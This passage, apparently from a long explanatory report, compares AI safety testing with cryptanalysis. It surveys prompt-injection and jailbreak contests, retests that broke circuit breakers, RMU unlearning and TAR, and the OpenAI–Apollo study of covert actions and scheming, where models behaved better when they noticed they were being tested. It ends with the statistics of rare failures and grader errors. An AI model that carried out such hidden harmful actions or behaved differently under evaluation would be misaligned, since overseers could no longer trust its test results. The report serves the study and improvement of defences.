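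The challenge ended with a symposium where the winning teams presented their work, according to a winner's account in ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. At least one winning entry is public, and other researchers can check it against the same model weights.

### Contests on AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks such as reading email or editing code. An attacker can hide instructions in material that an agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests, worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to hold a month-long contest in attacking agents. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and $171,800 in awards.

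A later contest focused on prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks for a share of $40,000. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and most were already in commercial use. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply.

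Every model failed at least once. Contestants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, with rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order so that contestants would not all target the same model. They had less control over contestants' skill, and a small number of experts had a disproportionate influence on the results. Contestants could also see more of the agent's situation than real attackers usually would, so the rates do not show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

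The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which runs the cipher competitions, but it played a much smaller part here. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that the centre helped with the method of analysis and would receive the data. It did not choose which models people should use. CAISI values such contests because human attackers adapt to each defence, whereas a fixed list of attacks soon goes out of date. It also reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but seldom the other way round. An organiser with little money might therefore learn most by directing attackers at the most robust model.

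Gray Swan has since repeated the contest with new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. By November, Reflection and other laboratories were also sponsoring a three-week public bounty on prompt injection, with large prizes. The bounty targets agents with the same supporting software that customers use, so a successful attack will be harder to dismiss as the result of artificial test conditions.

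Government institutes also test safeguards outside contests. Cunningham and colleagues thank the AI Security Institute, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of Anthropic's filters, but do not say what each found. Readers cannot tell whether these testers were the experts who broke the third version, or how long the government testers had and how far they got.

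### Compared with a cipher competition

| Event | Who could attack | Length of attack phase | What the organisers published | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's additional signatures | Anyone, with the full specification | 15 months in the first round alone | Every relevant comment in full | NIST, which designed none of the candidates |
| SaTML 2024 | Any registered team, without seeing the designs | A separate phase after defences closed on January 15 | All defences and conversations | An automatic check of the secret |
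| Anthropic's bounty, first round | 405 invited people | Two months | Totals and general findings | Anthropic's grading program |
| Anthropic's demonstration | Anyone | Seven days | Totals and general findings | Anthropic |
| gpt-oss challenge | Teams of up to five, with the weights | 21 days | Symposium talks and at least one entry | OpenAI and other laboratories |
| Gray Swan's prompt injection contest | Anyone, through a website | Three weeks | Statistics, test software and 95 attacks | Gray Swan's automatic graders |

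None of the AI events combines all the strengths of the cipher competition. SaTML comes closest, but its defences were small exercises that nobody relied on. The gpt-oss challenge gave the fullest access, but the testing took place after release. Gray Swan is independent of the developers whose models it tests, though several of those developers sponsored the contest and have employees among the paper's co-authors.

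### Short windows and prizes

Three weeks is short by cryptographers' standards, and there is direct evidence that it is too short. In Gray Swan's contest, successful attacks on every model accumulated at a roughly steady rate until the end, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

People also take time to start work, which uses up part of a short contest or bounty period. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) studied a ten-day contest on purpose-built targets in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. Of the 217 active teams, 68 solved their first challenge more than a day after the contest opened, but 158 solved theirs less than an hour after first launching a challenge. Many of the late starters had been busy or asleep.

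Dziemian and colleagues keep each contest short and prefer to repeat it with new models and scenarios, because attacks and defences change so quickly that a test on old models soon loses its value. This helps buyers choose between this year's products. It is less helpful for judging a training method, because the method may change between rounds along with everything else. A developer could learn more about a method by entering models trained with it in each round.

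Prizes influence what attackers look for. One valid attack is enough to break a cipher, but many AI contests reward attackers for how many questions they get answered, models they break or secrets they extract. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants earned their money once an answer reached half the required detail, and might have found stronger attacks if they had had a reason to continue. SaTML's organisers partly corrected for this. Each time another team broke a defence, it lost 15 per cent of its value, so after ten breaks it was worth a fifth as much. This steered attackers towards defences that few others could break. But SaTML's *Scoring rules, start time of the Evaluation phase, and other information* (2024) shows that the organisers were still settling the scoring after attackers had begun exploring the defences.

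A contest also gives people little reason to share unfinished work. Van Gent and Pulles published an unfinished line of attack on HAWK that anyone could continue. A contestant with a partial attack on an AI filter would do better to keep it secret and hope to finish it before the deadline. Anthropic did pay for partial successes, but other attackers could not read the reports and build on them.

The instructions given to attackers also affect how often they succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which only the instructions varied. They based the instructions on real ones, including some from Anthropic, Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute. Instructions with examples were associated with higher success rates, and those with explicit definitions of harm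 with lower ones. The attackers were AI models, so people may react differently. Organisers need a definition of harm to judge the results, but they may get fewer successful attacks if they include it in the instructions. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, because nobody can interpret the success rates without them.

### Secret results and disclosure terms

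Dziemian and colleagues released 95 of their 8,648 successful attacks, about 1 per cent. All 95 worked on Qwen, a model with downloadable weights, and none worked on the closed models. Each company received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American institutes received all the attacks. The organisers offer to run the larger collection on other models. This protects people who use the affected products and lets the companies train against the attacks. But outsiders cannot check whether the grader was right about the other 99 per cent, or whether a company's next model resists those attacks only because it was trained on them.

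Grading needs checking because graders make mistakes. In Anthropic's demonstration, the grading program refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent on one question. Anthropic found this when it reviewed the records, and calculated that 0.26 per cent of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. Errors this rare hardly affect an average, but they could matter in a contest where one success decides whether the defence held. Anthropic therefore regraded the entries of the two people who had stopped one question short. It reported these faults voluntarily, and nobody outside the company could have discovered them.

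Disclosure terms can hide failures as well as methods. SaTML's participants accepted from the start that the organisers might publish every conversation. Anthropic asked participants in its demonstration to follow its disclosure policy, and Sharma and colleagues left some details of the filters out of their paper to keep the system secure. Such caution is reasonable when an attack might help someone make a chemical weapon. A company can protect that information and still promise, before the attack phase begins, to publish the number of successful attacks, their severity and the effort they took. Without such a promise, outsiders cannot tell whether nobody broke the defence or a non-disclosure agreement prevents successful attackers from saying so.

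## Safety training methods retested by outside researchers

Researchers who publish a safety training method often release the weights of a model trained with it. Others can then test that model without an account, a deadline or a non-disclosure agreement, and publish what they find. This is the closest AI counterpart to public cryptanalysis. Most methods that outsiders have retested this way proved weaker than their designers had reported, though some results have held up.

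### Image classifiers and the comparison with AES

Outside retesting began with image classifiers. In 2017, the security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting maliciously altered images. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) lists their 2017 paper among several corrections that have taken researchers considerable time.

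A year later Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye examined the defences at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, writes that the vast majority of these defences did not make classifiers more robust. They only made the weaknesses harder for standard attack programs to find, and slightly modified programs found them.

Researchers kept proposing defences. Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, said that several hundred papers had proposed defences in a few years and that attackers had quickly broken most of the defences. He and three colleagues then retested 13 recent ones, expecting to find progress, and broke all 13 in two months. Ten of the papers had reported an adaptive attack by the designers, which was an improvement, but those attacks were too weak. The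 defences failed for much the same reason as in 2018, although their designers had argued at length that it did not apply.

According to Carlini, most of these defences had never worked, and poor testing had made them look robust. Proper testing is hard, especially for people without a background in security. Each of the main conferences received between 50 and 100 papers on defences, too many for the few reviewers who could judge the tests. Someone who has spent six months building a defence also has little reason to attack it seriously, because a defence broken by its own designer is hard to publish. LOKI's designers had more reason to attack their own cipher, because their attack helped to justify the redesign.

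Carlini also thinks reviewers encourage designers to claim too much. In his experience, reviewers reject a defence unless it is supposed to work against every kind of attacker, so good papers with narrower claims go unpublished.

In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared this record with that of symmetric cryptography, the branch that includes block ciphers. Cryptographers had needed less than six years to arrive at AES, which he called "basically perfect". Machine learning researchers had already spent longer and were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

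The comparison is somewhat unfair to machine learning. The AES competition was short, but its entrants had learned from years of public attacks on DES, LOKI and other ciphers. Cipher designers can also choose any reversible operation that scrambles well, whereas a classifier has to recognise animals and road signs, and nobody can specify exactly the right answer for every possible image. Carlini acknowledged that researchers had learned how to test a defence correctly if they tried hard, and that they could now prove for some classifiers of ordinary photographs that no sufficiently small change would alter the answer.

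In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues retested published defences for language models and found the reported results too optimistic. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) groups this finding with similar corrections from 2018 and 2020.

### Circuit breakers

Most safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still produce a harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the internal representations that lead to such answers. These representations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text.

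The method trains a model on two datasets, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and refusals. On the first dataset, training lowers the cosine similarity between the model's representations and those in an untouched copy. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have no direction in common. Training pushes it down to 0 so that the representations no longer lead to a coherent harmful answer. On the second dataset, training keeps the representations as close as possible to the originals. At the start only the first aim counts, and by the end both count equally.

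The designers expected the method to work even against attacks nobody had yet invented, because a harmful answer would depend on the same representations however an attacker obtained it. They tested two small models using nine kinds of attack and plain requests. The average success rate fell from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent on Mistral 7B and from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent on Llama 3 8B, though the most successful attack on the protected Mistral model still worked 23.3 per cent of the time. Scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1 per cent, but the Llama model's rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent. Zou and colleagues limited the claim to conversations in which the user sends a single message.

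Schwinn and Geisler published their retest about a month later. They used the designers' own models, code and grading program, and focused on attackers with access to the model's internals. The designers had reported that such attacks succeeded 15.7 per cent of the time against Mistral and 9.6 per cent against Llama. Schwinn and Geisler made a few simple changes to the test and raised both rates to 100 per cent.

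Part of that increase came from a different way of counting. With one answer per request, the retest reached 57.2 and 51.7 per cent. The rates rose to 100 per cent when Schwinn and Geisler drew 20 answers per request and counted a success if any of the 20 was harmful, so the final figures are not comparable with the originals. They also checked samples of the grader's verdicts by hand and found more harmful answers it had missed than harmless ones it had flagged.

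The same attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers, so the method gave no visible protection in this setting. Both the designers and the retesters say the setting gives an attacker unrealistically strong access for a closed model, whose users can only type requests. The setting matters mainly for models with downloadable weights.

Circuit breakers also blocked most attack attempts in another outside test. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes an automatic attack on a Llama 2 model to which the testers had added circuit breakers, using the designers' training program. The attack failed on all 100 requests in the first test and succeeded on 10 of 520 (1.9 per cent) in a larger one. Because the testers repeated the training instead of downloading a finished model, the result is also evidence that others can reproduce the method.

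In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to undo the safety training of several protected models by fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples) in five ways. Attacks then succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time on the Llama model with circuit breakers, against 72.5 per cent on the same model with ordinary refusal training. Circuit breakers were never claimed to resist fine-tuning, so this does not refute the claim made for them, but anyone planning to release a model's weights needs to know it. Six of the researchers had also worked on circuit breakers.

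### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

Unlearning is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals still can't extract it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a widely used unlearning method, now known as RMU, and a test for it. RMU pushes the model's representations of hazardous texts towards a random direction and is designed to leave its representations of other texts unchanged. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which measure expert knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge without asking for the dangerous knowledge directly. Guessing among the four options gives a score of about 25 per cent.

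After RMU training, models scored close to chance on the biology questions. Scores fell by about as much on 122 other biology questions that the benchmark's designers had withheld as too sensitive to publish, which suggests that the effect was not confined to the published questions. RMU was meant to stop attackers who can only query a model, and its designers had already found that fine-tuning could disable it.

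Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearning had removed the knowledge from the model. They had full access to the weights, and they chose most of their tests so that the model could not learn anything new about the subject from them. If its score recovered on those tests, the knowledge must still have been there. They compared RMU with NPO, a general unlearning method, and with ordinary safety training on the same subjects. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

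| Protection | General knowledge | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology, highest score in the main retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 64.4 | – |
| RMU | 57.1 | 29.9 | 64.7 |
| NPO | 52.1 | 29.5 | 47.4 |
| Ordinary safety training | 49.7 | 27.9 | 57.3 |

RMU did the least damage to general knowledge, but its protection disappeared completely. NPO resisted better in these tests, though more fine-tuning restored the knowledge in all three models. One test, a search for answers in the model's intermediate representations, recovered very little from RMU (31.8 per cent) and much more from ordinary safety training (48.2 per cent). A tester who used only that test would have concluded that RMU worked well.

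Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they gave themselves more access than RMU's designers had assumed. Their result refutes the idea that RMU erases knowledge, which was the main reason to prefer unlearning to refusal training, but not the narrower claim that it resists attackers who can only query the model. *REBEL* (2026) later came closer to testing that claim. It describes a search for prompts that recover knowledge from unlearned models, which had scored near chance on 100 of the biology questions. The search succeeded often enough that the paper calls current unlearning "superficial".

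Several of RMU's developers soon worked on a method meant to withstand fine-tuning. In their tests, fine-tuning attacks raised an RMU-protected model's biology score from 31.2 to 64.9 per cent on average, close to the unprotected model's 70.5 per cent.

### Tamper-resistant training

The new method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), trains the model against simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues first apply an unlearning step similar to RMU. They then run 750 rounds, each with a simulated attack that fine-tunes the model for 64 steps to try to restore the removed knowledge. After each attack, the training program adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would be less effective.

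Training minimises a measure of the simulated attack's success, multiplied by a weight, plus a measure of how much the model has lost on other subjects. Designers can raise the weight to make the model more resistant but less useful. When they raised it from 1 to 4 for biology, the average score after an attack fell from 39.9 to 35.2 per cent, and the score on other subjects fell from 62.5 to 54.7 per cent.

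The first version of the TAR paper claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 attackers. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), a team from Princeton and Google that included Carlini, retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They ran three of the TAR designers' own attacks on the designers' released model, using the designers' code, and repeated each attack five times with the examples in a different random order.

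According to the original paper, two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45 per cent. In the retest, the best run of each attack exceeded 60 per cent. The original figures lay within the range of the repeated runs, so the designers had reported them correctly. But an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result, which is hard to estimate from one run.

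Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, a similar earlier method. Its designers' code always presented the examples in the same order, so their tests could produce only one result. When the order varied, in two of the settings the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

When the retesters also changed the format of the multiple-choice questions slightly, the first TAR model's score rose from about 25 per cent to more than 45 per cent, without any fine-tuning. Its designers meanwhile released a second version because they had found biology texts among the material that the model was supposed to keep. The second version was no longer sensitive to the question format, but it had other weaknesses.

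| Test | Unprotected model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, % correct | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics, % correct | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming, % correct | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Other harmful requests answered, % | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Garbling of answers to basic biology questions (higher is worse) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

The last row measures how unlikely the answers are according to another language model. The questions were harmless ones such as "What is microbiology?", and the second TAR model often replied with nonsense. Both TAR models also answered harmful requests on other subjects more often than the unprotected model did, possibly because the new training had weakened the refusals learned earlier.

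Qi and colleagues advise designers to make narrower claims, rather than concluding that such methods are worthless. They give the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which means it can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know what the rating covers and don't take it to mean that the safe is unbreakable.

Tamirisa and colleagues largely accepted the criticism. In a February 2025 revision of their paper, they confirm that resistance varies with the order of the examples after 1,000 steps. They had traced the misleading results to a software fault. The program failed to apply the random seeds they had set, so the orders in the tests had all appeared in training too. They now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and report averages over three runs against 26 attackers. By these figures, the biology score rises from 28.1 to 35.2 per cent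 after an attack. The paper also reports that the method lowers scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

Counting fine-tuning steps is one of the few ways to measure an attacker's work in AI that resembles counting operations in cryptography. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the figure at several hundred for the best methods. But the same count can mean different things for different attacks, and a few hundred steps on a small model take little time or money.

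Hossain and colleagues built a common test for fine-tuning and similar attacks and applied it to 21 models with downloadable weights. They ran nine attacks, trying 40 configurations of each to find the most damaging. A grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and an attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general ability. Without that condition, an attack could score high for harmfulness while leaving the model too impaired to give useful help.

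Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack, including the five with special defences such as circuit breakers and TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's general ability score before any attack was about 0.18 with TAR, compared with 0.45 without it. These tests measured refusals, for which Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only a modest benefit, so they do not directly test TAR's main claim, which concerns dangerous knowledge.

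Hossain and colleagues also trained their own protected models with seven methods and found that none reliably withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2 per cent harmful. After the testers adjusted its settings, a method called Booster reduced the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR reduced it on another from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full attack, the same models still scored at least 0.82. The designers of these methods could therefore honestly claim that they may be useful against accidental damage or a careless attacker.

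In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) retested TAR and a newer method, SEAM, against attacks other than fine-tuning. Attack success rates rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent, though TAR generally held up better than SEAM. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper on three other models with downloadable weights, likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model on their own computers have easier ways to change its behaviour.

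### OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming test

Honest behaviour is harder to test than refusals. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes a training method against scheming, which it defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, and they published their results in September 2025, while the method was still at an early stage.

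The method teaches a model to read a short set of written rules and reason about them before it acts. The rules forbid deception and covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They also require the model to bring conflicts to people instead of settling them alone. The testers counted covert actions as a stand-in for scheming. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on a narrow set of situations and tested them on 26 evaluations with more than 180 different situations. Different researchers had built the tests, so that the models could not succeed just by repeating what they had practised.

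Covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. In OpenAI's own test of conversations typical of ordinary use, deception fell by only about half, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns that the two measurements are not directly comparable and does not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller.

One possible reason is that the models could sometimes tell they were being tested. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that mentions of being tested in the models' written reasoning rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent of cases for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. The testers edited o3's reasoning and showed that such thoughts make covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use. Ordinary training for ability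 can raise awareness much more. In one experimental run without any safety training, mentions rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Cryptanalysts do not have this problem, because a cipher works the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

Apollo also applied the anti-scheming training to a version of o4-mini that it had first trained to secretly sabotage a successor model. This suppressed most of the sabotage, but further red-teaming still found cases. In another test, Apollo took an o4-mini that already had anti-scheming training and trained it further in skills such as programming. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, still far below the original 8.7 per cent. Apollo judged the method "not sufficient for future models".

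Apollo was less independent than the academics who retested circuit breakers and TAR. It led the evaluations but also built some of the training situations, and both teams had the training and test data. However, Apollo could read the models' hidden reasoning, at a limited rate, which outsiders normally cannot do. The published verdict was also more critical than companies usually are when they announce their own new methods. In July 2026, Apollo called for outside evaluation of training runs to become a standard part of AI safety.

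### Which methods went through a cycle like LOKI's

TAR has come closest to LOKI's cycle of attack, repair and renewed attack. Its designers published it in August 2024 and released a second model that October. Others had attacked the second model by December, and the designers narrowed their claim in February 2025. Further retests followed in 2026. The sequence took about as long as LOKI's.

Like LOKI's designers, TAR's designers could also explain two of the faults, because these lay in the training data and testing software, which people can inspect, rather than in the model's weights. But LOKI91 was in some respects measurably harder to attack than its predecessor, while the second TAR model closed one gap, gave worse answers to innocent questions about biology, and differed from the first mainly in what was claimed for it.

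CRL, a later redesign of circuit breakers, extends the idea with a different training objective. Hossain and colleagues tested it and found that after harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model's average harmfulness score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected model. After malicious fine-tuning, both scored 0.85. RMU and TAR can also be seen as two stages of one redesign cycle, since TAR's designers set out to fix RMU's known weakness to fine-tuning and began with a similar unlearning step.

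Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence for image classifiers that a leading security conference had accepted. Its designers claimed more than 60 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change the brightness of every pixel by up to half of the full range. This is impossible because such an attacker can turn every image the same grey, leaving the classifier to guess among ten digits with an accuracy of no more than 10 per cent.

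Carlini found a fault in the designers' testing code, and changing one line reduced the measured accuracy to zero. The designers added a new component, which he also broke. They told him they had a further fix but did not describe it for more than six weeks. The code they then released changed about 300 lines, and he broke that version too. Nobody could learn much from these repairs, because the published paper described none of them and each new version was a different defence from the one reviewers had accepted. The cipher LOKI91, by contrast, came with a paper explaining the changes.

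Anti-scheming training has been through only the first part of a cycle of testing and revision. Apollo found that some failures remained, and Apollo and OpenAI planned further work. But independent researchers cannot repeat the test on the same trained models because OpenAI keeps the weights of o3 and o4-mini private.

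## What an attack shows: proofs about ciphers, failure rates for models

Attacks on ciphers and attacks on models yield different kinds of evidence. Anyone can confirm with pencil and paper that every LOKI89 key has 15 equivalents. Nobody can confirm in the same way that anti-scheming training cut o3's covert actions to 0.4 per cent of cases, because even with full access to the model, a second team might get a different figure by using other situations, another grader or a later version. The two kinds of evidence do overlap more than this example suggests.

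### A fixed algorithm and a sampled answer

A cipher is a fixed algorithm, so a proof that it has some weakness holds permanently for every copy. If an attack takes little enough computation to run, other people can test it without following the argument. They can choose a new key and see whether the attack recovers it, as Fluri and colleagues do in their benchmark, and nobody has to grade the result.

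This certainty applies only to weaknesses. Nobody has proved that AES is secure. It has survived more than 25 years of attack, which is the same general kind of evidence as a model's clean test record.

A language model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities computed from the text so far. It may refuse the same request 999 times and answer it the next time. It therefore has a failure rate, which depends on the requests, the sampling method, the grader and the model version.

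In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of sampling. They gave five small models 313 undisguised harmful requests. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then drew 10,000 answers to each request with the words sampled at random. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

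| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

A model's failure rate also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

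A model's failure rate can change while the model is in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The typical rate varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during that time.

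### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 requests at random from a model's expected traffic and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent, and lower when p is higher. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most 0.1 per cent. When no trial fails, statisticians approximate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of trials.

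This is weak assurance for a popular product. At ten million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 10,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one a day, the tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure. A single failure among the original 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16 per cent.

An attacker can use the same arithmetic. If each attempt works 0.1 per cent of the time, 1,000 independent attempts all fail with a probability of 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent, so at least one succeeds with a probability of 63 per cent. After 3,000 attempts the probability is 95 per cent. (Angell and colleagues give the example of a one-in-a-million failure and a million requests a day, and put the chance of at least one failure a day at roughly 1. One is the average number of failures. The chance of seeing any on a given day is again 63 per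 cent.)

Testers often lack independent trials. If they draw 100 answers to each of 30 requests, they have 3,000 answers but have sampled only 30 requests. Even if none of the answers is harmful, up to 9.5 per cent of similar requests might still produce a harmful answer under the same test.

In a red-team exercise, one person's attempts build on one another, so it makes more sense to count teams than queries. Suppose ten teams try to refute the illustrative claim about 40 tasks, and all fail. Even if they sent a million queries between them, that amounts to ten trials, and up to 26 per cent of teams like them might still succeed. That figure also assumes that the organisers drew the teams at random from everyone able to attack the model.

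### Graders and rare failures

All these figures assume that the grader makes no mistakes. When failures are rare, even a small error rate can badly distort the result. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect for Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. If the true rate of violations is θ, the grader flags a share rθ + f(1 − θ), where r is the share of violations it catches and f is the share of acceptable items it wrongly flags.

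The same formula applies to a model's answers. Suppose 0.1 per cent of them are harmful, and the grader catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. In a million answers, it flags 900 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 0.19 per cent, nearly double the true rate. If the developer then cuts the true rate to a tenth, the grader flags 90 harmful answers and still about 1,000 harmless ones, so the measured rate falls only to 0.11 per cent.

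Testers can reverse the formula to calculate the true rate as (measured rate − f)/(r − f). This requires a good estimate of f, and people must check a great many answers to get one. Among 10,000 harmless answers, they would find about ten false alarms, which is consistent with any value of f from roughly 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from under 0.01 to 0.16 per cent. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same formula to adjust the pass mark. With the grader in this example, a limit of 0.1 per cent on real failures becomes a limit of 0.19 per cent on flagged answers.

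Failures that the grader misses are harder to correct for. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI agents that handle transactions, reports a grader that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a grader catches one failure in five, the true failure rate after 3,000 trials without a flag could be as high as about 0.5 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent. Without independent human labels, a measured rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate.

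Attacks make grading even less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic graders with more than 6,000 human labels, on answers that five kinds of attack drew from four models. When the sample contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did little better than chance. The test was hard because people labelled only answers that another automatic grader had already flagged, which excluded plain refusals that are easy to classify. But flagged answers are the ones counted as successes in an attack success rate. In one comparison, an attack that relies on very many attempts had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

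The results for 10,000 answers per request may suffer from the same problem. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can make mistakes, but the table shows only what the grader flagged.

Graders also err in different directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares a purpose-built classifier with general language models grading the same answers. The classifier flagged too many answers as harmful, while the language models missed harmful ones. A sentence of refusal could also mislead a grader about harmful content that came after it. The paper recommends that testers report how their grader performs on a human-labelled sample of the same data, so that readers can judge how much of a difference between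 two models might be due to grading.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Few testers can run 30 million trials, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from fewer. A request that a model refuses throughout a test may still have some chance of producing the unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows that behaviour. They then predict how high the largest of these probabilities will be among many more requests.

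Jones and colleagues give a request with elicitation probability p a score of −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line for a broad class of distributions. By extending the line, they can use a test of 1,000 requests to estimate the score that only one request in 100,000 would reach.

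They tested this mainly on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and were too low in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low in 72 per cent of cases. To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can convey the same information in many ways.

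The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousand times the size of the test. A service that handles billions of requests a day would require extrapolating much further, and nobody can check such an extrapolation before release.

Later work has reduced the number of answers needed to estimate the individual probabilities. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and sample from that. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it, divided by the unsafe version's. This matched the results of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, 500 answers were enough. The method requires access to the model's weights.

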